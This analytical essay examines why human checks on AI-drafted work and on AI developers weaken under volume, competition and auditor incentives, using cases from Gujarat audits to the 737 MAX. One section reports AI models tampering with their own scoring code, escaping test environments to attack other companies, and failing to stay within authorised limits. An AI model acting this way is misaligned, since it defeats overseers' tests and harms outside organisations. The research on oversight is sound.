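Hiring and training reviewers takes months, while software can double the number of drafts overnight. The office could therefore release no more than 50 drafts a day for each reviewer at work. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review, and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output, and that they decide in advance which changes can go without human review.

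Limits on intake work best when the extra work is optional. If volume doubled because a benefits office began recalculating awards monthly, the office can go back to recalculating them once a year. If more people are applying for benefits, a limit only makes them wait at an earlier stage. Some of the Patent Office's work is also optional, because applicants can file repeatedly for the same invention. In a proposal for the Hamilton Project, an economic policy programme, Frakes and Wasserman recommended limiting these repeat applications and giving examiners more time.

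Spreading the work evenly also helps. Suppose the office receives 500 drafts one day and 1,500 the next, and reviewers spend 8,000 minutes checking each day. An average of about 14 errors a day then escape, up from 12 when the office receives 1,000 drafts every day, because the additional errors reviewers catch with more time per draft on quiet days are fewer than those they miss with shorter checks on busy days. Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring regulators to spread drug approvals over the year, or giving some drugs approved in busy periods a second review before final clearance. The benefits office could similarly recheck a share of the refusals from its busiest days before they take effect.

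A minimum review time would stop reviewers from approving drafts in batches. If the office's software required a draft to be open for eight minutes before approval, reviewers could no longer skim 2,000 drafts a day, and the backlog would grow by 950 drafts a day. The rule would not give reviewers more time, but managers would see from the backlog that they had too few reviewers.

Reviewers can meet a minimum review time without paying attention. They can answer email until the time is up, or open several drafts at once so that the timers run together. A fixed minimum also makes them spend time on simple files that they could have spent on complicated ones. Even if reviewers also had to enter the income from the payslip, the office would not know whether they had read the letter about the claimant's mother.

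## How competition and incentives weaken a check

An institution that could afford more reviewers may still lose business by hiring them. Suppose the benefits office hands its claims to a contractor, and two firms with the same AI system bid for the work. One firm reviews each draft for the standard eight minutes, which costs $6. The other takes two minutes, which costs $1.50. On the office's curve, reviewers catch only 26% of errors in two minutes, so the second firm lets through about 30 wrong decisions a day, compared with 12 at the first. But the second firm can bid $4.50 less per draft and decide claims sooner, and every draft still carries a reviewer's approval.

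The extra errors cost about $35 per draft, nearly eight times what the shorter check saves. Most of that loss falls on claimants, who have no part in choosing the contractor. The second firm makes more money by checking less as long as it pays for less than about 13% of the loss.

### The share of the loss that a firm bears

The same reasoning gives the length of check that a firm would choose. A firm that pays a share s of each $2,000 loss will keep checking until the next minute costs more than it saves the firm:

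minutes = ln(16s) ÷ 0.15

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and 16 is how many dollars of loss a check prevents at its start for each dollar it costs.

| Share of the loss the firm bears | Minutes it would choose | Escaped errors a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 13.9 | 5 |
| 25% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 12.5% | 4.6 | 20 |
| 6.25% | 0 | 40 |

Each time the share halves, the firm cuts 4.6 minutes from the check and the number of escaped errors doubles, even though nobody is careless. Catalini and colleagues make the same argument about whole economies, where deploying unverified AI becomes rational for each firm because it keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk.

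An outside auditor could tell the office which contractor checks properly. But if the contractor chooses and pays the auditor, a lenient auditor will win more work than a strict one. The best evidence on this problem comes from factories and garages rather than from AI.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered the most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. The scheme had several safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

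Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed audit with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000.
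- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed best with these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

To see how the old system performed, the researchers also back-checked some of the other plants without telling their auditors. The auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, and 73% as only just within it. The back-checks found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

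The reform cut such false readings by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm gave fewer false readings for plants under the reform than for the others. The firms evidently already knew how to measure pollution, and they reported it more honestly when a plant could no longer dismiss them for doing so.

Some false reporting continued under the reformed audits, where 39% of particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. But about six months after the last audit visits, the plants with these audits polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the other plants, and the largest reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those plants, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the sample.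 Honest reports probably changed behaviour because plant owners expected the regulator to act on them.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Higher pay alone is a poor explanation, because Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the measurements properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. A well-paid auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor who faced back-checks but depended on plants for future work would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples.

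Back-checks should work even better on benefit decisions than on pollution, because a claimant's file stays the same between the audit and the back-check. A chimney's emissions change from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest back-checker can get different readings. If an auditor certified 1,000 of a contractor's decisions and a second team re-examined 200 of them, the office could look into every file on which the two disagreed.

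### Vehicle testers who compete for customers

New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions and fixes the price of a test, but drivers choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests from 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year, and a garage that loses a driver also loses repair work, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

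Garages with more rivals nearby passed a larger share of cars. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher, and the difference was slightly larger after the researchers controlled for the age, mileage and model of the cars. Because 93% of cars passed overall, Bennett and colleagues calculate that each extra rival led a garage to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

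The study didn't observe anyone cheating, but several results make it unlikely that cleaner cars or better mechanics explain the higher pass rates in areas with more facilities. Some facilities tested only their owner's fleet, such as police cars or a utility's vans, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of facilities nearby. Competition had the largest effect on older models, whose test is easier to manipulate by erasing stored fault codes, and little effect on luxury cars, whose owners seldom switched garages. Competition also increased leniency more at garages in their first year than at established ones.

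The effect in New York was small, at one car in 100, and a study of Chile suggests this is because the garages already faced so much competition that another rival made little difference. The Chilean government decides how many firms may test vehicles in each area, and about half of the areas have only one. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) tracks older vehicles before and after the government allowed another firm into an area. The chance of passing the whole inspection at an existing station rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions part alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations rejected about half as many cars.

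The effect was strongest where only one firm had previously operated in the area, and it began at least two quarters before the new competitor opened. Barahona and colleagues think it began early because stations were building a reputation for easy passes. When they applied Bennett's method to Santiago, where many firms compete, they found almost no effect there either.

They also report that air pollution rose by about 20% at monitoring stations in areas with a new competitor. That figure is less certain than the pass rates, because the government mostly added firms where the number of vehicles was growing, which would also increase pollution. Traffic accidents did not change measurably.

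In the April version of the paper, Barahona and colleagues conclude that only a single tester per area can solve the problem, with firms competing for the contract instead of for drivers. The version published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* (2026), says more cautiously that single testers prove effective. The researchers also propose keeping several firms but assigning each driver to one and taxing drivers who switch.

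In both countries customers wanted their vehicles to pass, so a reputation for leniency brought a garage more business. Reputation improves a check only when the people who choose the checker want an accurate result. A bank buying fraud-detection software usually wants to know whether it works, but a supplier that needs a certificate for its benefits system to meet a deadline may not.

### Testing before release at AI developers

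AI developers run their own checks before releasing a model, including tests of whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into computers. A developer that spends more time on these tests releases its model later than its rivals. If a dangerous ability goes unnoticed, people outside the company may suffer most of the harm.

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced its testing time. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarises the change as a cut from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one current tester called the change "reckless". Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) links the cuts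 to OpenAI's race to release updated models and keep its competitive edge.

The number of days spent testing is a crude measure of thoroughness, since a company may automate tests that once took people weeks. Better evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI's system card for o3, a model released that same month, METR's work on o3 and a smaller model spanned 15 days. METR wrote that it evaluated the models "in a relatively short time" and with only simple tools around them, and that more effort might well have brought out higher performance (TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*).

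METR's fifteen-day evaluation of o3 still found an important problem. In 5 of 24 attempts at a task that involved making code run faster, the model tampered with the program that scored it. METR found no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but warned that its tests might have missed this. A longer evaluation might or might not have found more. OpenAI later gave METR access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, so outside access did not keep getting shorter.

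In 2026, the New York Times reported on emails it had seen in which two OpenAI employees warned that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests (*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, reprinted by DT Next). According to the employees, executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other organisations.

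The employees spoke anonymously, and nobody has shown that the monitoring they wanted would have prevented the attack. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes all such reports seriously and is improving its security, but recognises "a need to move faster". Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems.

The people who check can lose their standing as well as their time. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* relays another Financial Times report, that in July 2026 OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among senior staff elsewhere, reportedly to simplify the company before it sold shares to the public. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains.

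In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new safety policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

There is a serious argument for requiring a developer to pause only if it has a significant lead. A developer that stops alone gives up its position, and if a less careful rival carries on, the danger to everyone else may hardly fall. But if two developers are level and both adopt this condition, neither has to pause, even if both know that their safeguards are inadequate. The policy would then excuse developers from pausing when competition is strongest.

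### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026 while its rivals continued. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The Guardian, as relayed by The Insider in *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, reported that the suspension lasted two weeks, that OpenAI was making wider use of AI systems to monitor others under test, and that some of its largest planned training runs remained on hold.

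OpenAI gave two reasons. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company now required stronger evidence, at every stage of training, that a model behaves as intended. Internal tests had also suggested that its coming model, Astra, might be approaching the hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical, so the company required its strictest protections for all work on Astra.

In September OpenAI went further and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026)). The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

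These decisions are evidence that companies can show restraint even when they compete. OpenAI was racing Anthropic to build the best model and to sell shares on the stock market, but it still accepted the delay of a pause in August and cancelled a product's release. The cancelled release is the stronger example because an internal test led to it, whereas the pause followed an attack on another company.

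But both pauses came after the Hugging Face attack, when another escape would have hurt OpenAI far more. A US senator was already demanding that the leading companies stop development, and investors were deciding what the company was worth. In the contractor's calculation, OpenAI was bearing a larger share of the loss. The pauses therefore fit the incentive account quite well. They can't show how a developer would respond, in a year without a scandal, to a worrying test result that no outsider knew about.

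### Can liability and reputation do the job?

If firms check too little because others bear the loss, the law could make the firms pay for that loss. In the table above, a contractor that pays for the whole loss chooses a check of 18.5 minutes, which is also the length at which an extra minute stops being worthwhile for all parties combined. The office wouldn't need to prescribe or inspect checks, and the contractor would have an incentive to find cheaper methods. Catalini and colleagues favour liability rules of this kind, and expect firms to specialise in insuring the output of AI systems.

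Liability works this well only if injured people notice the error and claim compensation. Suppose the contractor must pay full compensation of $2,000, but only one wrong decision in ten leads to a successful claim. The contractor then bears only 10% of the loss, so it chooses a check of about three minutes and misses 25 errors a day. To restore the longer check, a court would have to award $20,000 for each $2,000 loss. A small contractor might not have that much money, and even a very large company might be unable to pay for a catastrophe caused by an AI model.

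Officials face similar limits when they punish firms directly. In 2010, New York's motor vehicle department carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of testing stations and suspended or revoked 175 licences, equal to about 1.5% of the number of facilities in Bennett's data. Stations facing more competition were still more lenient. Barahona and colleagues describe enforcement in Chile as already intensive, and doubt that the state could credibly threaten a penalty worse than taking away a firm's right to operate.

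Shared losses don't prove, though, that more verification would help. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent uses some of it for useful work and diverts the rest to an unauthorised goal, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The more capacity the agents divert, the likelier a common loss that hits every firm. The share of profits that people can expect to keep is

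1 − q + ρq,

where q is the probability of the common loss and ρ is the fraction of output that survives it. If q is 10% and ρ is 40%, they keep 94%. Each firm is too small to affect q, so it ignores the risk that its own agents add for everyone else.

Pinter finds that higher spending on verification does not necessarily make people better off, even though one would expect such firms to spend too little on it. In this model, verification means paying to reduce an agent's incentive to divert capacity. When all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, the firms compete for staff to complement that work, and wages rise. Useful work then becomes less profitable, which pushes the agents partly back towards diverting capacity.

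However, Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can make people better off, so the model does not support leaving these spending decisions to the market. It suggests that adding checks while AI capacity stays the same may achieve less than expected. The figures are illustrative, since Pinter obtained plausible values by asking AI models for them, and the model concerns agents with their own goals rather than errors such as misread payslips.

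### Do court sanctions deter invented citations?

Cao credits the threat of court penalties with keeping lawyers checking their citations. Whether it should work depends on a calculation that each lawyer makes, perhaps without noticing:

expected penalty = chance that the draft contains an invented case × chance that someone notices × cost of being caught.

Suppose looking up every case in a brief takes an hour, worth $300. Someone notices an invented case half the time, and being caught costs the lawyer $20,000 in fines and lost clients. Checking then saves money on average if more than 3% of AI drafts contain an invented case. A lawyer who thinks the figure is 2% won't check, and lawyers who have never been caught may well underestimate it. Courts could offset this by raising penalties or by searching for the cited cases themselves, which software can do in seconds.

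A growing number of sanctioned filings wouldn't show that deterrence has failed. Suppose that lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 400,000 in the next:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted briefs | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Share with an invented case | 2% | 1% |
| Share of these that someone notices | 25% | 50% |
| Known cases | 500 | 2,000 |

Known cases have quadrupled even though the lawyers have become twice as careful. Greater use of AI and greater readiness to look for its mistakes both push the count up. To measure deterrence, someone would have to draw a random sample of filings from each year and look up every citation, including those in briefs nobody had complained about.

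A single prominent failure is also a poor measure of how well human review works. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a 2026 opinion post on a European Commission website, says that lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious American law firms, filed briefs citing cases that AI had invented. The post calls this conclusive proof that no human review can catch an AI's confident errors.

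The incident shows that even an exceptionally valuable reputation does not guarantee that a firm will check its work. An invented court case is among the easiest errors to expose, because anyone with a legal database can search for it. The failure is therefore better evidence that nobody ran the search, or acted on it, than that people cannot find such errors. It also does not show how many of the firm's other briefs were sound.

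### Who should choose an AI developer's auditor?

An outside audit can help where liability and fear of scandal fall short, but a law or contract that calls for an "independent" auditor does little by itself to make the audit reliable. Gujarat's original auditors were certified, separate companies with limits on their workload and compulsory rotation, yet more than a quarter of their readings were false in the plants' favour. Reliability depends more on who selects the auditor, who pays, and whether anyone repeats the work.

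| Arrangement | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, original audits | The plant | The plant, at a negotiated price | The regulator, rarely |
| Gujarat, reformed audits | Researchers, at random | A central fund, at a flat rate | Engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of readings |
| New York emissions tests | The driver | The driver, at a price the state sets | The state, which audits every station |
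| Chile, single tester per area | The government, by tender | The driver, at a price set in the tender | The government |

A law that required AI developers to commission a yearly audit, but let them choose and pay the auditor, would repeat the arrangement in the first row. It might still achieve something, because an auditor would have to put its name to a report and an accusation of fraud would be serious. But a developer that disliked a strict report could hire someone else the following year. Adding more audit firms to the market would probably not help. Bennett and colleagues cite research on bond ratings, which the borrower pays for, showing that the arrival of a third agency led to more generous ratings.

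Governments face the same temptation as companies. The Australian department that hired Deloitte was paying it to examine the department's own penalty system. Nothing suggests that Deloitte shaded its findings, but the arrangement gave it no incentive to report anything its client would dislike. The problem is sharper in aircraft certification, where regulators let manufacturers' own employees do some of the checking.

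The outside tests of OpenAI's models in 2025 were voluntary. OpenAI decided who got early access and shared only a subset of its own test results with METR. METR published its full report, so readers could compare it with the summary in OpenAI's system card. Publication protects against a developer that misrepresents the findings, but it can't make up for a test that was too short or one that the developer never invited.

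A version of Gujarat's reform would suit AI audits in several respects. A public body could keep a list of qualified auditors and assign one to each developer. Developers could pay into a common fund. A second team could repeat a fifth of the tests without warning, and auditors' later fees could depend on how closely the two sets of results agreed. Repeating a test is easier with a model than with a factory chimney, if the developer keeps the version the auditor examined. Auditors would need to run each test several times when a model's answers vary.

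Two conditions that held in Gujarat may be missing for AI audits. The experiment could draw on 42 audit firms in its first year. If only three or four organisations can test the most advanced models, each will repeatedly audit the same developers, and random assignment will do less to prevent close ties between them. AI auditors would also need a regulator that uses their reports. Before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator considered the audits so unreliable that it gave most of them only a cursory look, but it had its own inspectors and could shut down a plant. An AI auditor who reports a dangerous model to an agency without such powers has to rely on the developer to stop the release.

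Reforms of this kind are also rare. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the American securities regulator testified in favour of requiring companies to change their auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the rule.

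## How aviation, spaceflight, nuclear power and medicine keep checks working

Industries in which a missed error can kill people were protecting their checks from deadlines and budgets long before anyone used AI to draft decisions. One of their main worries is drift, in which practice gradually departs from the written procedure without anyone deciding to change it. For example, the benefits office's reviewers might skip the unused documents in a file on busy afternoons, then gradually stop reading them at all.

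### Rasmussen's model of drift

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) describes work as movement inside a space with three limits. Beyond the first, the organisation fails financially. Beyond the second, staff have more work than they will accept, and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe. Managers push work away from the first limit by demanding efficiency, and staff move it away from the second by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pressures push work towards the third limit. People also vary how they work from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of molecules in a gas. They tend to keep any variation that saves effort and causes no visible trouble.

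A check can weaken in steps too small to notice. Suppose the benefits office compares its average review time with the previous quarter's and accepts any fall of up to 5%. If the time falls by 5% every quarter, the average review shrinks from eight minutes to 4.3 over three years. The wrong decisions that reviewers miss rise from 12 a day to 21, though no single quarter adds more than one a day.

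Having several layers of protection can hide the weakening of one layer, because the others usually still prevent an accident. Suppose the office has both a checking model and human reviewers, each missing 30% of errors, and their misses are unrelated. Of 40 errors a day, 3.6 then escape. Because a person reads every draft anyway, the staff who maintain the model make it less sensitive to reduce false alarms, and it now misses 50%. The reviewers speed up because software has already checked the draft, and they now miss 50% too. Each group would expect 6 errors a day to escape if it counted only its own change, but the two changes together let 10 through.

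Rasmussen found this pattern in the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry disaster. The people responsible for cargo, passenger numbers, scheduling and the ship's design had each saved time or money in their own area, and none of them could see how the savings combined. He concluded that if one person had not made the final mistake, someone else would probably have caused the accident later.

He thinks stricter enforcement of the rules is a poor remedy. Staff almost never follow written rules to the letter, and civil servants can go on strike just by following them exactly. After any accident, an investigator can therefore find someone who broke a rule, even if everyone had been breaking it for years. He thinks safety campaigns work only while managers keep them up, and that people tend to use up any extra margin of safety. He recommends showing people where the limit is and letting them practise working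 near it.

His model describes how organisations behave, but he does not measure how strong either pressure is. His examples are also all accidents, so they can't show how often organisations under the same pressures stay safe. The studies of patent examiners and vehicle testers are better evidence that time and money change how people check.

### Challenger and the damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had seen damage to O-rings on earlier flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA kept flying despite this damage, and called the process "the normalization of deviance".

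According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers tried to diagnose and fix each problem, for example by adding heat-resistant putty to the joint. The shuttle kept returning, so the fixes seemed to work. Each joint also had a second O-ring, which had held whenever the first was damaged. NASA waived its requirements for the rings, which in effect made some erosion acceptable, as Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger tragedy* explains. In Vaughan's account, engineers judged new damage against what they had already accepted, so the standard loosened a little each time. She called this "an incremental descent into poor judgment", as quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

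Successful flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Challenger's last launch was the 25th of the shuttle programme. Even if every launch had carried a 1 in 25 risk of disaster, the chance of the first 24 all succeeding would have been more than a third.

NASA's engineers also had trouble telling a warning from ordinary noise. Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that the shuttle was experimental and that many of its parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission. O-ring damage looked like one more anomaly, and its importance became obvious only after the accident.

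Challenger differs from the usual picture of drift because managers reviewed the damage and formally decided to accept the risk. But nobody ever decided to move from the original standard, which allowed no erosion, to the one that applied in January 1986. Paperwork therefore doesn't prevent drift if reviewers compare current conditions only with recent ones, not with the original standard.

Vaughan found that no one broke a rule or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk. Her account challenges the earlier, conventional story, which Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* summarises, that managers under pressure knowingly overrode engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters. The night before the launch is the hardest part to reconcile with her account. Thiokol's engineers warned against launching in such cold weather, their managers first supported them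 and then reversed the recommendation, and Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval.

The two accounts may be right about different periods. Years of accepted damage help explain why the warning from the engineers, who lacked the data to prove that cold made the seals fail, sounded weak. Pressure to launch helps explain why managers demanded proof of danger instead of proof of safety. NASA had also waived the relevant requirements, which makes the claim that no one broke a rule less reassuring.

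The remedy depends on which account is right. If managers knowingly gambled, NASA needed different managers or harsher penalties, but if they sincerely believed the launch was safe, their replacements could make the same mistake. Something similar happened in 2003, when NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after coming to accept foam hitting the vehicle during launch. The investigating board found the same pattern in both accidents. This supports Vaughan, but she worked on the board's report, so its agreement is not independent confirmation.

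### Independent verification in nuclear facilities

Nuclear operators try to keep one person's mistake from influencing the person who checks it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993), written for the department's own nuclear and industrial sites, describes two kinds of check:

- In **independent verification**, a second qualified person checks the work later, without having watched it.
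- In **concurrent dual verification**, two people identify the equipment separately, agree on what to do, and then one acts while the other watches.

The guide prefers verifiers to check the work afterwards, rather than watch it being done, wherever possible. Suppose an operator reads a procedure, finds the label on a valve, turns the valve and ticks the box. Someone watching will naturally assume it was the right valve, even if the operator misread the label. A verifier who arrives later with the procedure has to find the valve and read the label personally, and is likely to notice if the operator turned the wrong one.

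The second method is for actions that a later check can't put right. Connecting a temporary wire to the wrong terminal might shut down critical equipment at once, so the two people have to agree on the terminal first. A command stopping payment to 300 claimants would pose the same problem at the benefits office, so two people should draw up the list separately and compare the results before either runs the command.

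The guide lets a site skip the second check on a component if setting it wrongly would not affect the system, or if an operator would notice the mistake immediately. The site can also replace the usual check with a remote one where a verifier would receive a significant dose of radiation. A supervisor has to approve each exemption. Indicator lights showing a valve's position are not enough to justify an exemption, though a verifier may use them alongside other readings. The same rule would suit an AI system's confidence score, which is a similar kind of indicator.

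The guide assumes that two operators are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. Separating them stops one from copying the other, but Knight and Leveson's experiment shows that people working apart can still make the same mistakes.

There is little direct evidence of how many errors independent verification prevents. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, reports that significant events at US nuclear plants fell by almost 99% between 1985 and 1999, from 2.38 per unit a year to 0.03. It credits programmes to reduce human error, and calls the effect "proven". But the figures compare only two dates. Plants also improved their equipment, training and management in those years, and second checks were only one part of the programmes.

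A check can also be described as independent when it isn't. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Performance-Based Operations Assessment Overview* (2014) tells assessors to confirm that independent verification is "truly performed independently".

### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before giving them to a patient. But Koyama and colleagues' 2020 review of 13 studies, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found too little good evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors.

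In the largest useful study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses at an Australian children's hospital give more than 5,000 doses. Where the rules required a double-check, nurses nearly always did one, but it was almost never independent. The first nurse usually told the second what the answer should be, for example by saying the dose aloud, and the second confirmed it. Errors were not significantly less common after these "primed" checks than after a check by one nurse.

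Errors were less common when nurses double-checked a medicine without being required to, perhaps because nurses who chose to ask for help paid more attention. But the two groups of medicines differed, and the nurses who asked may have been more careful anyway, so this does not show that making checks optional would prevent errors.

A simulation gives a more favourable result. Douglass and colleagues, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (2018), planted two errors in an emergency exercise for 43 pairs of nurses. The first was a wrong vial, which nurses could catch by reading the label. With a single check, 54% noticed it, and with a double-check, 100% did. The second was a dose wrongly calculated from the patient's weight, and checking it meant redoing the calculation. Only 9% noticed it with a single check and 33% with a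 double-check, so two-thirds of the pairs who double-checked still missed it. The trial was small and the nurses knew that someone was observing them, so it suggests what a double-check can do rather than what one usually does.

A second reviewer in the benefits office would cost another $6 a draft, or $6,000 a day, and would have to prevent at least three escaped errors a day to cover that cost. If the two reviewers' misses were unrelated, the second would prevent 8.4 a day. Under the formula for correlated misses, the second review costs more than it saves when the correlation rises above about 0.64. The correlation could easily be higher than that if the second reviewer sees a colleague's approval before starting.

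The office could also give the first reviewer the extra eight minutes. On its detection curve, one 16-minute check catches the same number of errors as two independent eight-minute checks. A second reviewer is better only if they know a rule the first doesn't or would otherwise see the case differently. Showing them the first reviewer's answer removes much of that advantage.

### Authority to stop the work: the Boeing 737 MAX

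A person who finds a serious problem also needs the power to stop the work and a reason to use it. Many people had formal power over the design of the Boeing 737 MAX, but it still went into service with a fatal fault. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots could not recover.

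The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that aircraft designs meet safety rules, but it lets manufacturers do much of the work. Some Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, judge on the FAA's behalf whether Boeing's designs comply. Boeing pays them, and they work among colleagues who want the aircraft finished.

The practical case for this arrangement is that the FAA could not repeat Boeing's work, and Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, gives figures of about 400 certification engineers at the FAA and 40,000 or more engineers at Boeing. Any regulator that oversees an AI developer faces a similar imbalance.

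The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) examines how the arrangement worked and cites a survey Boeing conducted of its authorized representatives in 2016, when certification was at its busiest. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model, and its managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. In 2012 they cut 2,000 hours from testing of the 737 MAX's electronics.

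The committee found four cases in which authorized representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests. Boeing feared that presenting MCAS as a new function would increase costs and lead to more certification work and pilot training, so in 2013 one representative agreed not to present it that way. Others knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond in four seconds. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. In 2016 another representative asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data, as it later did in both crashes, but nobody raised the concern outside Boeing.

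Democratic staff wrote the House report, and a survey of those who chose to reply can't establish how common the pressure was. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in 2021, finding that Boeing's system did not ensure that these employees were adequately independent. The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

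The FAA therefore had the power to refuse the design but lacked the information that would have given it a reason to. South Africa's Cabinet was in the same position with the draft AI policy. The authority of the FAA's own specialists was also weak. According to the House committee, managers sometimes overruled them in Boeing's favour. In a 2020 draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 49% of respondents did not believe anyone would address safety concerns, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason colleagues did not report them.

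### What changed by 2026

Before the aircraft returned to service in late 2020, Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors instead of relying on one. The summary of the FAA (2022) review lists reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and forbids them to interfere with employees who act on the agency's behalf. Whistleblowers later told the Senate Commerce Committee that FAA offices were still short of staff and that delegation still carried a risk of undue pressure. The inspector general's website lists two of the office's 14 recommendations as open. One is for the FAA to update its rule on modified aircraft to deal with new technology.

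The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to operate. The agency began issuing them itself for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported comparable findings about production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own, and returned the task to Boeing on 20 July 2026.

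Boeing regained the final check on each completed aircraft, though headlines such as Scripps News' *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes* (2026) can suggest a full return to the old system. That check is separate from design approval, which is where the MCAS failure occurred. Boeing's employees had continued to do some design approval work for the FAA while the company lacked the final check, and in May 2025 the agency renewed Boeing's general authority for three years.

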